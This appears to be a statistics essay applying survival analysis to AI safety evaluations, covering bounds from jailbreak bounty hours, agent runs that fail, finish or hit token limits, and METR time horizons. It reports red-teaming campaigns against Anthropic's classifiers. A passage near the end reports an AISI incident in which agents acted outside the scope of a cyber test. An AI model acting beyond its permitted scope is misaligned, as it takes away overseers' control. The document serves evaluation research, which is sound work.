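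Suppose 100 people attack a model for 10 hours each, and another model gets five people for 200 hours each. Nobody succeeds. Both tests have 1,000 hours of exposure, so both bound the hazard at 0.003 per hour. If the hazard is constant, we can turn that into a break probability for any length of attack. If it isn't, we have only the number of people who got that far:

| Design | Constant hazard, by hour 10 | Constant hazard, by hour 200 | Any hazard, by hour 10 | Any hazard, by hour 200 |
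|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 10 hours each | 3.0% | 45% | 3.0% | no bound |
| 5 people, 200 hours each | 3.0% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

A total of 1,000 hours of red-teaming without a successful attack could mean that 100 people each tried for 10 hours or that five people each tried for 200. The first test doesn't show whether the system would withstand a 200-hour attack, because every attacker might have succeeded at hour 11. The second does test attacks of that length, but with only five people. Readers can't tell which test was run if the report gives only the total hours.

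If testers stop at different times and the hazard isn't assumed constant, the bound at hour $t$ depends only on how many testers reached that hour. Suppose the ten sessions from earlier had all ended at the same hours but without a jailbreak. With a constant hazard, the bound would be 0.06 per hour, or 45% by hour 10. Without that assumption, the bound at hour 10 is 78%, because only two testers got that far and the whole risk might come after the other eight left.

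Ruling out long attacks therefore takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attackers would succeed within 200 hours, we would need 299 people to try for 200 hours each and all fail, which is nearly 60,000 hours of work.

### Published red-team hours

The best-documented examples are tests of Constitutional Classifiers, extra models that screen the inputs and outputs of Claude, Anthropic's language model. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype for bounties of up to $15,000. They count 183 as active, meaning that each made at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked. To qualify as universal, a jailbreak had to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each in at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.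 None of the 113 submitted reports met this standard.

Anthropic's web page of the same title, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes a week-long public demo of a later version in February 2025. The demo had eight questions about chemical weapons, and four participants got through all of them. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports another bounty, which tested a successor that uses less compute. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts. One attack got answers to more than five of the eight questions, which the paper calls a high-risk vulnerability, but none got answers to all eight.

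| Test | People counted | Estimated hours | Universal jailbreaks | How it ended | Upper bound per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype bounty | 183 | 4,720 | 0 | after two months | 0.63 |
| Public demo | 339 | 3,700 | 1 | after seven days | 1.28 |
| Successor bounty | not reported | 1,736 | 0 | not reported | 1.73 |

(If a test of fixed length has one break, the number divided by the exposure is 4.74 instead of 3.00.) All three bounds assume that every hour of attack carries the same risk, regardless of who is attacking or how long they have been attacking.

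For the prototype, the bound corresponds to at most one universal jailbreak per 1,580 hours. If we count people instead of hours, there is at most a 1.6% chance that someone like these participants succeeds in the time they choose to spend. The participants spent 26 hours on average, but the paper's main text doesn't show how the hours were divided among them. If a few people did most of the work, we have little evidence about a typical attacker who keeps going for 50 hours. The successor's paper doesn't give the number of participants, so we can't calculate a per-person bound there.

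#### A clean record after five days

The demo shows how quickly a result with no failures can change. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days.

If Anthropic had closed the demo after five days, and people had attacked at a steady pace, it would have recorded about 2,640 hours of attacks without a full clearance. By the rule of three, the expected number of clearances in the remaining two days would have been at most 1.2. Even at that limit, the chance of four or more clearances was only 3%, so the hazard probably wasn't constant. Working through eight questions takes time. Anthropic also didn't announce its prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 until the third day, which may have attracted better attackers or made people try harder.

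It also matters which event we count. One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is a rate at which the prototype bounty would still have had a 28% chance of finding nothing. So the two results are compatible with equally strong safeguards. At the rate of four clearances, the chance of a clean bounty would have been only 0.6%. (The comparison is rough, because the questions, classifiers and feedback were different.)

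#### Comparing the successor with the old system

Cunningham and colleagues also report a bounty on a previous-generation system. In 695,000 queries, red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, four of which were universal. In the successor, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, but in far fewer queries.

If the successor were no harder to break than its predecessor, and the four universal jailbreaks fell at random among all 893,000 queries against the two systems, there would be a 37% chance that none fell on the successor. Under the same assumptions, there would be a 15% chance that the successor had at most one of the 14 high-risk vulnerabilities. The results suggest an improvement but don't establish one. Four of the eight questions and the payment rules also changed between the campaigns.

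The paper notes that the successor's one high-risk break took 30 hours, longer than the quickest break of any other system. But the quickest of 13 breaks will usually take less time than a single break, even if the systems are equally strong. Cunningham and colleagues expect the time to the quickest break to depend on the amount of testing, and use breaks per thousand queries as their main measure.

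#### What counts as a failure

A count of zero can also depend on what the testers count as a failure. One report in the prototype bounty seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had triggered. They excluded the report because the classifier had worked. That makes sense for a test of the classifier alone, but someone attacking the whole system would still have got the answers. Counting the report as a failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.63 to 1.0 per 1,000 hours.

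Similar disputes arise after release. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. It helps to define what counts as a failure before testing and to let someone other than the developer apply that definition.

### Whose hours are they?

The demo's total counts only the 339 people who answered at least one question. Counting everyone who tried it gives 13,960 people and more than 10,000 hours, or about 43 minutes each. With one universal jailbreak, this lowers the bound from 1.28 to about 0.47 per 1,000 hours. The safeguards are the same, but most of the extra hours came from people who never got past the first question. Anthropic used the smaller group to measure resistance to people with some experience of jailbreaking.

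Experts find jailbreaks in far fewer hours. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, including one that took more than seven hours. It doesn't report how many testers worked on each system. One break after seven hours is weak evidence about the average, which could be from about 2 to 280 hours under a constant hazard. But even 280 hours is far below the 1,580-hour minimum from the prototype bounty. The systems and definitions were different, so we can't attribute the whole gap to skill.

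In a more direct comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report that participants in the bounty on an intermediate version made 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. According to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore did not hold for the attackers who matter most.

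Such expert tests may become rarer. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that AISI will not get to test new models from either company.

Pay affects who takes part and how long they stay. The prototype bounty paid out $95,000, about $20 per estimated hour, and most participants earned far less than the maximum. Someone who can earn more elsewhere might give up early, so the hours could come disproportionately from less skilled people. On the other hand, bounty participants learned which answers had passed and could try again, and the demo had an automatic grader. Real attackers get no such help, so these tests may have been easier in that respect.

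#### Attackers who know the same things

The formula for $n$ attackers treats each person as a separate test. If the attackers all read the same forums and try the same published techniques, they will tend to fail for the same reasons. Suppose the 183 people in the prototype bounty fell into 30 groups whose members would all succeed or all fail together. We would then have 30 independent tests, and the bound would rise from 1.6% to 9.5%.

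Teams raise the same problem. The demo's universal jailbreak came from two people working together, whom Anthropic counts as one participant.

Shared knowledge is a bigger problem after release, because one person can publish a jailbreak for everyone else to use. The relevant measure is then the time until anyone finds one. At the prototype's bound of 0.63 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours, 10,000 hours of attacks in a week, roughly the demo's total, could produce about six. The absence of failures in the prototype's test therefore doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak within days of a popular release.

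#### How good are the hours?

Any error in the hours makes the bound wrong by the same factor. If the true exposure was half the estimate, the bound should be twice as high.

Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into fixed blocks of time and counted every block in which a person used the system. They then calibrated the totals against participants' own estimates from a survey. The 90% interval is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, which puts the bound between 0.40 and 0.92 per 1,000 hours. They warn that relying on self-reports may make the estimate too high. They paid participants $50 per survey and told them that the payment didn't depend on the hours they reported, which removes one reason to exaggerate.

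The successor's 1,736 hours come from logs, and the 30 hours for its one high-risk break is the attacker's own estimate. Logs don't record time spent planning away from the computer, but the estimate may include it, so dividing one figure by the other would combine two different ways of measuring time.

Attempts are easier to count, but they are not independent. The successor received about 114 attempts per hour, so many were probably automated or small edits of the previous one. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 15 universal jailbreaks per million attempts, which applies only to attempts made in the same way.

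### Adding a prior belief

If the hazard were above the 95% bound, a test like this would come out clean less than 5% of the time. The bound doesn't give the probability that the hazard is low, or that the next 1,000 hours will pass without a break. Calculating those probabilities requires Bayesian statistics, which updates a prior belief with the data.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, apply this to software that has run without failing. They describe the prior belief about $\lambda$ with a gamma distribution, whose parameters $a$ and $b$ act roughly like $a$ failures already seen in $b$ hours. After $x$ failures in $t_0$ hours of testing, the belief is another gamma distribution, with parameters $a+x$ and $b+t_0$. Averaging $e^{-\lambda t}$ over it when $x = 0$ gives the probability of surviving another $t$ hours:

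$$P(T > t \mid \text{no failures in } t_0) = \left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a.$$

To represent ignorance, they use the prior with $a=1$ and $b=0$, which reduces this to $t_0/(t_0+t)$. The chance of lasting another $t_0$ without a failure is then one half. This prior also gives a 95% probability that $\lambda$ is below $3/t_0$, the same number as before.

After 4,720 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak, the prototype would have a 32% chance of lasting another 10,000 hours of similar attacks without one. The successor, after 1,736 such hours, would have a 15% chance. Its chance is lower only because people tested it for less time.

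A more confident prior gives better odds, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours and can test for only 1,000 hours. With $a=1$, the median after a clean test is $b+t_0$, so $b$ must be 999,000. This person already believed in a median of 999,000 hours before the test, and the test raised it by 0.1%.

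A developer's track record is one possible basis for such a belief. Littlewood and Strigini show that, starting from ignorance, $n$ successes in $n$ earlier products give a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ that the next will succeed, so five successes give 86%. This assumes the new product resembles the old ones, and they point out that nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. A language model with new abilities may be vulnerable to attacks that nobody could have used on the previous one.

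### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

Engineers had this argument about aircraft software long before language models existed. A common requirement for such software is a failure probability below one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate that a system that just meets this requirement would fail about once in ten billion hours. Seeing one failure would take, on average, more than a million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is this low would take three times as long, with no failures in that time.

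#### Fixing faults as they appear

One possible way round this is to repair each fault and predict the reliability of the repaired program from the trend. Reliability engineers call this a growth model. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it removes less risk. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for one experimental program and found that they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

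Developers who patch jailbreaks as people report them are likely to face the same diminishing returns. A patch, a new release or a change in settings can also introduce a new weakness, so hours without a failure before the change don't fully count after it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released with two levels of safeguards, and hours spent attacking one version can't simply be added to hours spent attacking the other.

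#### Adding more layers

Combining several moderately reliable safeguards helps less than it would if they failed independently, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. If three programs each failed independently on one input in a million, two of them would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

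Layers of AI safeguards may share weaknesses too. The successor classifier combines a separate language model with a probe, a simple classifier that reads Claude's internal activity. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's predictions correlated less with the language model's than two language models' predictions did with each other. This is a good reason to combine them, but it doesn't justify multiplying their failure rates. To show that joint failures are extremely rare, we would still have to test the combined system for as long as before.

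#### Replies

Many systems don't need to be that reliable. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidelines never credited safety-critical software with a failure probability better than one in 10,000 demands. A test of about 30,000 demands without a failure is feasible and would support that figure at 95% confidence. The rest of the plant then has to stay safe when the software fails. For a chatbot, this could mean watching for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and updating the safeguards quickly after someone breaks them. Anthropic says it could do both in real use, though it did neither in the demo.

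Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that it is possible to quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that refusing to try can mean missing chances to reduce risk. He accepts that it won't be practical in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 similarly highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognising that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

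AI developers also have an advantage over aircraft manufacturers, because they can test thousands of copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli allow that very low failure rates are measurable when a system rarely receives inputs in use and engineers can test it much faster than that. Three million automated attempts without a successful attack would put the average success rate below one in a million per attempt. But some targets could be much easier to break than this average suggests, and the result only covers the kind of attack tested. Littlewood and Strigini require test inputs to be statistically representative of those in real use. That is difficult when an attacker is looking for inputs that nobody has tried, and running more copies doesn't help.

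Finally, we can include the possibility that the argument itself is wrong. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, study what follows from an expert's claim when the expert is not certain of it. Suppose an expert is 95% sure that an attacker has less than a 1% chance of breaking a model. In the worst case, the chance is 1% if the expert is right and 100% if not, which averages to

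$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.0595,$$

or about 6%. Most of that comes from the expert's doubt. To get the worst case below one in 1,000, the doubt itself would have to be below one in 1,000, and more clean hours from the same attackers won't reduce it if the doubt is about whether better attackers exist.

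## Agent runs that finish, fail or run out of budget

A red-team session ends either with a jailbreak or without one. An agent run can also end because the agent has completed its task. Suppose an agent is moving a company's records to a new database. It might finish the move, it might delete the only copy of the records and make the move impossible, or it might reach its token limit with half the records still to move.

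The run that reached its limit is right-censored, because the agent could still have succeeded or failed. The completed run is not, because an agent can't fail at a task it has already finished. Statisticians call completion a *competing event*, an outcome after which the failure can no longer happen. (Handing the task back to a person is another. Agents that quit because they are stuck come up in a later section.)

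### When a run has failed

Agents make many mistakes that they later fix, so the event has to be an error that makes success impossible. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) counts a step as an error only if the agent commits to it, the evidence at the time shows that it is wrong, and it leaves no path to a solution.

Judging whether a path remains can be hard. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, instead called an error unrecoverable if the agent never recovered from it in the log. They studied 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. Half had made their decisive error by step 7, and half were past recovery by around step 12. These medians exclude the data set's 610 successful runs. Of all 1,794 runs, about a third were past recovery by step 12.

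A definition based on the log depends on where the log stops. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), some agents took up to 78 steps to recover from an error. If a cap stops a run ten steps after a mistake, we don't know whether the agent would have fixed it. It makes sense to record that run as censored unless the damage is clearly permanent, as with the deleted records. A check that takes more compute is to start several copies of the agent from the same point and see whether any recover.

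### Two hazards

The *cause-specific hazard* of failure, $h_f(t)$, is the rate at which runs fail at time $t$ among those still going. Completion has its own hazard, $h_c(t)$. A run is still going only if it has neither failed nor finished, so

$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t \left[h_f(u)+h_c(u)\right]du\right).$$

The *cumulative incidence* of failure is the share of all runs that have failed by time $t$:

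$$F_f(t) = \int_0^t S(u)\,h_f(u)\,du.$$

The hazard is multiplied by $S(u)$ because only runs still going at time $u$ can fail then.

Suppose runs fail at a rate of 0.1 per hour and finish at a rate of 0.3 per hour. Then

$$F_f(10) = \frac{0.1}{0.1+0.3}\left(1-e^{-0.4\times 10}\right) = 0.245.$$

By hour 10, 24.5% of runs have failed, 73.6% have finished and 1.8% are still going. Even with unlimited time, only 75% would finish.

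Treating the finished runs as censored gives a very different answer because it removes the completion hazard from the calculation. The estimated chance of failure by hour 10 is then $1-e^{-0.1\times 10}$, or 63%. According to *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials*, a Kaplan-Meier estimate of this kind gives the risk as if no other event could happen first.

The 63% figure can be useful when an agent gets a new task as soon as it finishes the last one. It is then the chance of at least one fatal error in ten hours of continuous work, provided every task carries the same constant hazard. For someone handing over a single task, the relevant figure is 24.5%.

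The cumulative incidence of failure also depends on how fast the agent works. If runs finished at 0.6 per hour and the failure hazard stayed at 0.1, only 14.3% would fail by hour 10. The agent would be just as likely to fail in any given hour of work, but it would spend fewer hours on each task. It therefore helps to report both hazards alongside the share of runs that failed.

### The Aalen-Johansen estimator

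Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, uses a version of the cumulative incidence that counts attempts. If $f_t$ and $c_t$ are the chances of failing and finishing at attempt $t$, given that the run is still going, then

$$F_f(K) = \sum_{t=1}^{K} f_t \prod_{j=1}^{t-1}(1-f_j-c_j).$$

The Aalen-Johansen estimator replaces these chances with the shares in the data. At each time $t_j$ when a run fails or finishes, let $r_j$ be the number still going just before and $d_{fj}$ the number that fail. The estimate is

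$$\hat F_f(t) = \sum_{t_j \le t} \hat S(t_{j-1})\,\frac{d_{fj}}{r_j},$$

where $\hat S$ is the Kaplan-Meier curve with failures and completions both counted as events, and $\hat S(t_0)=1$.

Here are ten invented agent runs. Two had a limit of 4 million tokens and the other eight had a limit of 10 million.

| Tokens (millions) | Runs still going | What happened | $\hat S$ just before | Adds to failed | Adds to finished |
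|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 failed | 1.00 | 0.10 | |
| 2 | 9 | 2 finished | 0.90 | | 0.20 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 failed | 0.70 | 0.10 | |
| 4 | 6 | 2 reached their limit | 0.60 | | |
| 5 | 4 | 1 finished | 0.60 | | 0.15 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 failed | 0.45 | 0.15 | |
| 8 | 2 | 1 finished | 0.30 | | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 reached its limit | 0.15 | | |

By 10 million tokens, an estimated 35% of runs have failed, 50% have finished and 15% are still going. Treating the finished runs as censored would raise the estimated failure share to 49%.

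If every run has the same limit, the Aalen-Johansen estimate is the share of runs that have failed by time $t$, for the same reason that the Kaplan-Meier estimate matched the attack success rate when budgets were equal. The estimator is useful when limits differ, as they did in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. For three of the older models, AISI's progress curves average 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and 5 runs from there to 100 million. A plain average can jump at 10 million just because the group of runs has changed.

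### Scoring a run that hit its limit

The ten runs give three different success rates, depending on how we score the three that hit their limits:

| Score for a run that hit its limit | Success rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 4 of 10, or 40% | How often does the agent finish within its limit? |
| Left out | 4 of 7, or 57% | Of the runs that ended by themselves, how many finished? |
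| Censored | 50% | How many would finish if every run had 10 million tokens? |

Scoring these runs as failures is right for a user who will impose the same limit. But this example had two limits. Only 20% of the runs had finished by 4 million tokens, and the estimate for 10 million is 50%, so 40% isn't the success rate at either limit.

Most evaluators score runs that hit their budget cap as failures. Bouke reviewed 102 evaluations of agent safety published between January 2025 and September 2026 and found that 79 did not separate runs that ran out of budget from runs that failed. Readers of those results can't tell an agent that went wrong from one that needed more time.

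Leaving out runs that hit the token limit biases the results towards tasks that end quickly. AISI found that agents need more compute for tasks that take people longer, so a token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Zhao and colleagues left out 1,197 of a possible 5,040 runs because they ended abnormally or never completed, mainly because of problems with the test infrastructure. Long runs have more time to crash than short ones, so crashes are unlikely to be random, and leaving out crashed runs could also bias the results.

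Scoring capped runs as censored gives an estimate only up to the largest limit in the data. In the example, 15% of runs would still be going at 10 million tokens, so the success rate with unlimited tokens could be from 50% to 65%.

A run that fills its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) counts as a failure if users will have the same window, and as censored if they will have a larger one. Evaluators can also keep the run going, as McFadyen and colleagues did by replacing earlier turns with a summary whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens.

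#### Runs that failed before the limit

An agent that has made a fatal error often keeps working without detecting it. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), six models detected only 20% to 38% of their own failures without a hint, after an average delay of 9 to 42 steps depending on the model. Many runs that reach a limit may therefore have failed long before.

In the example with constant hazards, suppose that no agent notices its fatal error and every run has a ten-hour limit. About 26% of runs would reach the limit, and 93% of those would already contain a fatal error. Scoring all the capped runs as censored would treat them as if they could still succeed with more time. Someone has to read the capped transcripts, or at least a random sample, and record any fatal error at the step where it happened.

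Hidden failures also make long limits expensive. The security company Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, this cost fell at first as the budget grew, because few runs succeed on a very small budget, then rose as more of the money went to runs that could no longer succeed. In the constant-hazard example, each success would take 3.3 hours of agent time if every run stopped at its fatal error. If failed runs carried on to the limit, it would take 5.9 hours with a ten-hour limit and 9.2 hours with a twenty-hour limit.

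### How much more budget helps

McFadyen and colleagues gave every run on a benchmark the same token limit and recorded when each run first reached its best score. For tasks marked right or wrong, their curves show the cumulative incidence of success. The table compares the largest budget evaluators typically allow with the larger one in this experiment. The fourth column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget, calculated by dividing each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget grew.

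| Benchmark | Budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1M to 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 | mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64K to 5M | 11.9 | 6.3 | one or two of six |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 | 9.2 | all six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16M to 30M | 0.3 | 1.0 | some |
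| HealthBench (medicine) | 16K to 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 | none |

McFadyen and colleagues describe both software benchmarks as having little room for improvement beyond typical budgets. That fits SWE-Bench Pro, but TerminalBench's gain was small mainly because its budget grew by only 37%. For the same proportional increase, it was improving almost as fast as FrontierMath. (Their test for "still improving" is also lenient. A model passes if its score rises by 0.3 points over the last doubling of the budget.)

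The way runs ended puts a rough ceiling on the gains from a larger token limit. When agents on TerminalBench learned whether each answer was correct, 65.8% of runs succeeded and 13.2% ran out of tokens. The other 21.0% stopped because the agent kept submitting the same answer. If those stuck runs would never have succeeded, a larger token limit could raise the success rate to 79.0% at most. For a tenfold increase to add another 9 points, about two thirds of the runs that ran out of tokens would have to succeed, which seems optimistic if many had already made a fatal error. On SWE-Bench Pro, only 0.3% of runs with feedback ran out of tokens, so a larger limit would hardly matter unless the rule for stopping stuck agents also changed.

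Reading the result for a small budget from the early part of a long run also assumes that the agent would behave the same way under either limit. An agent that knows its limit may pace itself differently with 10 million tokens than with 100 million. Bouke points out that in such cases the estimated hazards are valid for the tested limit but may not apply to another.

#### Multi-step cyber tests

The gains are clearer in cybersecurity. AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. About 8% of the tasks became solvable only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. All ten models in the analysis by McFadyen and colleagues were still improving at 50 million. AISI cautions that results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, suggest this pattern may not hold for all software engineering tasks. The small gain on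 SWE-Bench Pro is consistent with that.

AISI also tested agents on The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a corporate network, with a limit of 100 million tokens. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, and that average was still rising at the limit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished in 6 of 10 runs. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer version's average had levelled off before the limit, although AISI expected further gains beyond 100 million tokens.

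The levelling off is hard to interpret because a finished run can't add any more steps. Once six of ten runs have finished, only the other four can raise the average, so the curve flattens even if those four are progressing as fast as before. A better test would measure how often the unfinished runs complete another step.

#### Continuing a run or starting again

Extra budget can allow a longer run or several fresh ones. In the constant-hazard example, a quarter of runs eventually fail, however large their budget. If failures were independent, two fresh runs would both fail only about 6% of the time.

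In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on 14 open-ended problems with numerically scored solutions. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If all attempts are independent draws from the same distribution, the odds that the best of $n$ beats the best of $m$ are $n$ to $m$. Making ten times as many fresh attempts therefore raises the rating by 400 points.

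The four agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens. Some initially gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, but all four were gaining less than 400 at the largest budgets. On one packing puzzle, splitting 100 million tokens into three sessions beat a single long session by 264 points and ten short sessions by 355. A few long sessions may therefore use a large budget better than one very long session or many short ones, although the best split depends on the task.

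Fresh runs help only if someone can tell which one succeeded, and even then they don't always help. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting TerminalBench's budget across ten runs raised the chance of at least one success from 65.7% to 72.0% on average, but lowered it for Claude Opus 4.6.

### Errors that repeat

An agent working for weeks will make many errors and fix most of them, so the time to its first error is of little use for judging such a deployment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the constant-hazard model only as a baseline. Under that model, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has slightly less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. Agents that can recover from errors may do much better.

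Suppose an agent makes 0.5 errors per hour and quickly recovers from 80% of them. The other 20% are fatal, so the failure hazard is 0.1 per hour, as in the earlier example. A second agent makes errors at the same rate but recovers from 90%, which halves its failure hazard. With completions still at 0.3 per hour, 24.5% of the first agent's runs fail by hour 10, compared with 13.9% of the second agent's. Both agents make their first error after an average of two hours of work, so time to first error would not distinguish them.

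For errors that repeat, the natural measure is a rate, the number of errors divided by the total exposure. If the rate may change over time, we can estimate the average number of errors in a run that keeps going until time $t$:

$$\hat M(t) = \sum_{t_j \le t}\frac{d_j}{r_j}.$$

Here $d_j$ is the number of errors at time $t_j$ and $r_j$ is the number of runs still going. Unlike in a Kaplan-Meier calculation, a run stays in $r_j$ after an error it can recover from.

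At 0.5 errors per hour, an agent working continuously for ten hours would make 5 errors on average. But most single-task runs end well before hour 10, so the first agent would make only about 1.2 errors per task in that time. To estimate errors per task, we multiply each term in the sum by $\hat S(t_{j-1})$.

*LH-Bench* (2026) reports error counts that suit this approach. It recorded 590 errors in 96 runs in which agents turned designs into code, or about one error for every 14 tool calls (requests by the agent to run a command or use other software). Nearly every run probably had at least one error, so the share of runs with an error would give us almost no information.

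| Agent | Runs | Errors | Errors per 100 tool calls | Unrecovered errors per 100 tool calls | Runs that deployed the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 32 | 152 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 27 |
| Codex | 34 | 273 | 8.2 | 2.1 | 21 |
| Gemini CLI | 30 | 165 | 7.9 | 2.9 | 30 |

Gemini CLI had the highest rate of unrecovered errors, but it deployed its work every time. Many of those errors can't have been fatal to the task, though deployment alone doesn't show that the work was good. A useful log would record separately whether the agent fixed an error and whether the error made the run unable to succeed.

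Recovery rates also depend on the kind of error. Agents in *LH-Bench* recovered from 70% of errors overall. They fixed more than 85% of those with clear, structured messages, such as compiler errors, but only 17% of those with ambiguous signs of a configuration problem. In *When to Intervene?*, agents recovered from 55% of errors on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks. The desktop and web figures count only recoveries seen before the log ended. If an error was still unfixed then, its recovery time is right-censored, so the share eventually fixed could be higher.

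Errors tend to cluster, which makes an estimated error rate less certain than if the same number of errors were independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. The first failure may have made later ones more likely, or some files may have been harder to edit, which would be another case of frailty, this time between tasks.

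In a more serious example, AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 cases of agents acting outside the scope of a cyber test, across 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs. If the 17 actions had been independent and equally likely in every run, they would have affected about 14 runs. AISI traced most of the actions to one sustained line of activity. For harm this serious, the share of runs with at least one such action (21% for Mythos 5) is probably more useful than the average of 0.4 actions per run. Error bars for either figure should come from resampling whole runs.

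## Whether a time-horizon curve is a survival curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the best-known measure of what agents can do, the *time horizon*. This is the length of task that an agent completes with a given probability, usually one half. Length is measured by the time a person would need for the same task, not in tokens or hours of computing.

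METR publishes the estimates. For most tasks it pays skilled people to try the task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. (It leaves out failed attempts, a choice that a later section examines.) Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks in the suite behind METR's chart up to May 2026, and for 29% of them METR had to use an expert's figure instead of measured times. Each agent usually gets six runs at a task, and a program scores the result at the end. METR then fits a logistic curve to the success probability $p$ at human time $t$:

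$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a - c\,\log_2 t.$$

The 50% horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side is zero, so $t_{50} = 2^{a/c}$. Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, ran METR's code and got $a = 4.13$ and $c = 0.70$ for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with time in minutes. Its 50% horizon is $2^{5.9}$ minutes, or about an hour, and the same fit gives an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

We can also write the curve as

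$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/t_{50})^{\beta}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{c}{\ln 2},$$

which statisticians call log-logistic. It starts at 1 and falls towards 0, just as a survival curve does, and it is tempting to read it as one. The agent sets out on a long task, and $S(t)$ is the chance that it has made no fatal error by minute $t$.

A survival curve follows the same units through time, whereas METR's curve compares different tasks. Each task has one length, and nobody records how the agent was doing halfway through. An agent that fails an eight-hour task may have gone wrong in the first minute or the last. Task length also measures how long people take, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean two hours of working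 alone.

The distinction affects how to supervise an agent. If the agent's hazard falls as it works, a supervisor should check it early and then leave it alone. If the hazard rises, it is better to check late or to split long tasks into short ones.

### From a half-life to a falling hazard

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed the simplest survival model, in which an agent has a constant hazard of failing for each minute the task would take a human. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, it has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

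A constant hazard also fixes the ratio between horizons. The 80% horizon should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 = 0.322$ times the 50% horizon, or 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR estimated 15 minutes, and Ord considered this close enough given the noise. He explained the constant hazard by describing a long task as a chain of subtasks in which one failure ruins the whole chain, with agents not very good at recovering from mistakes.

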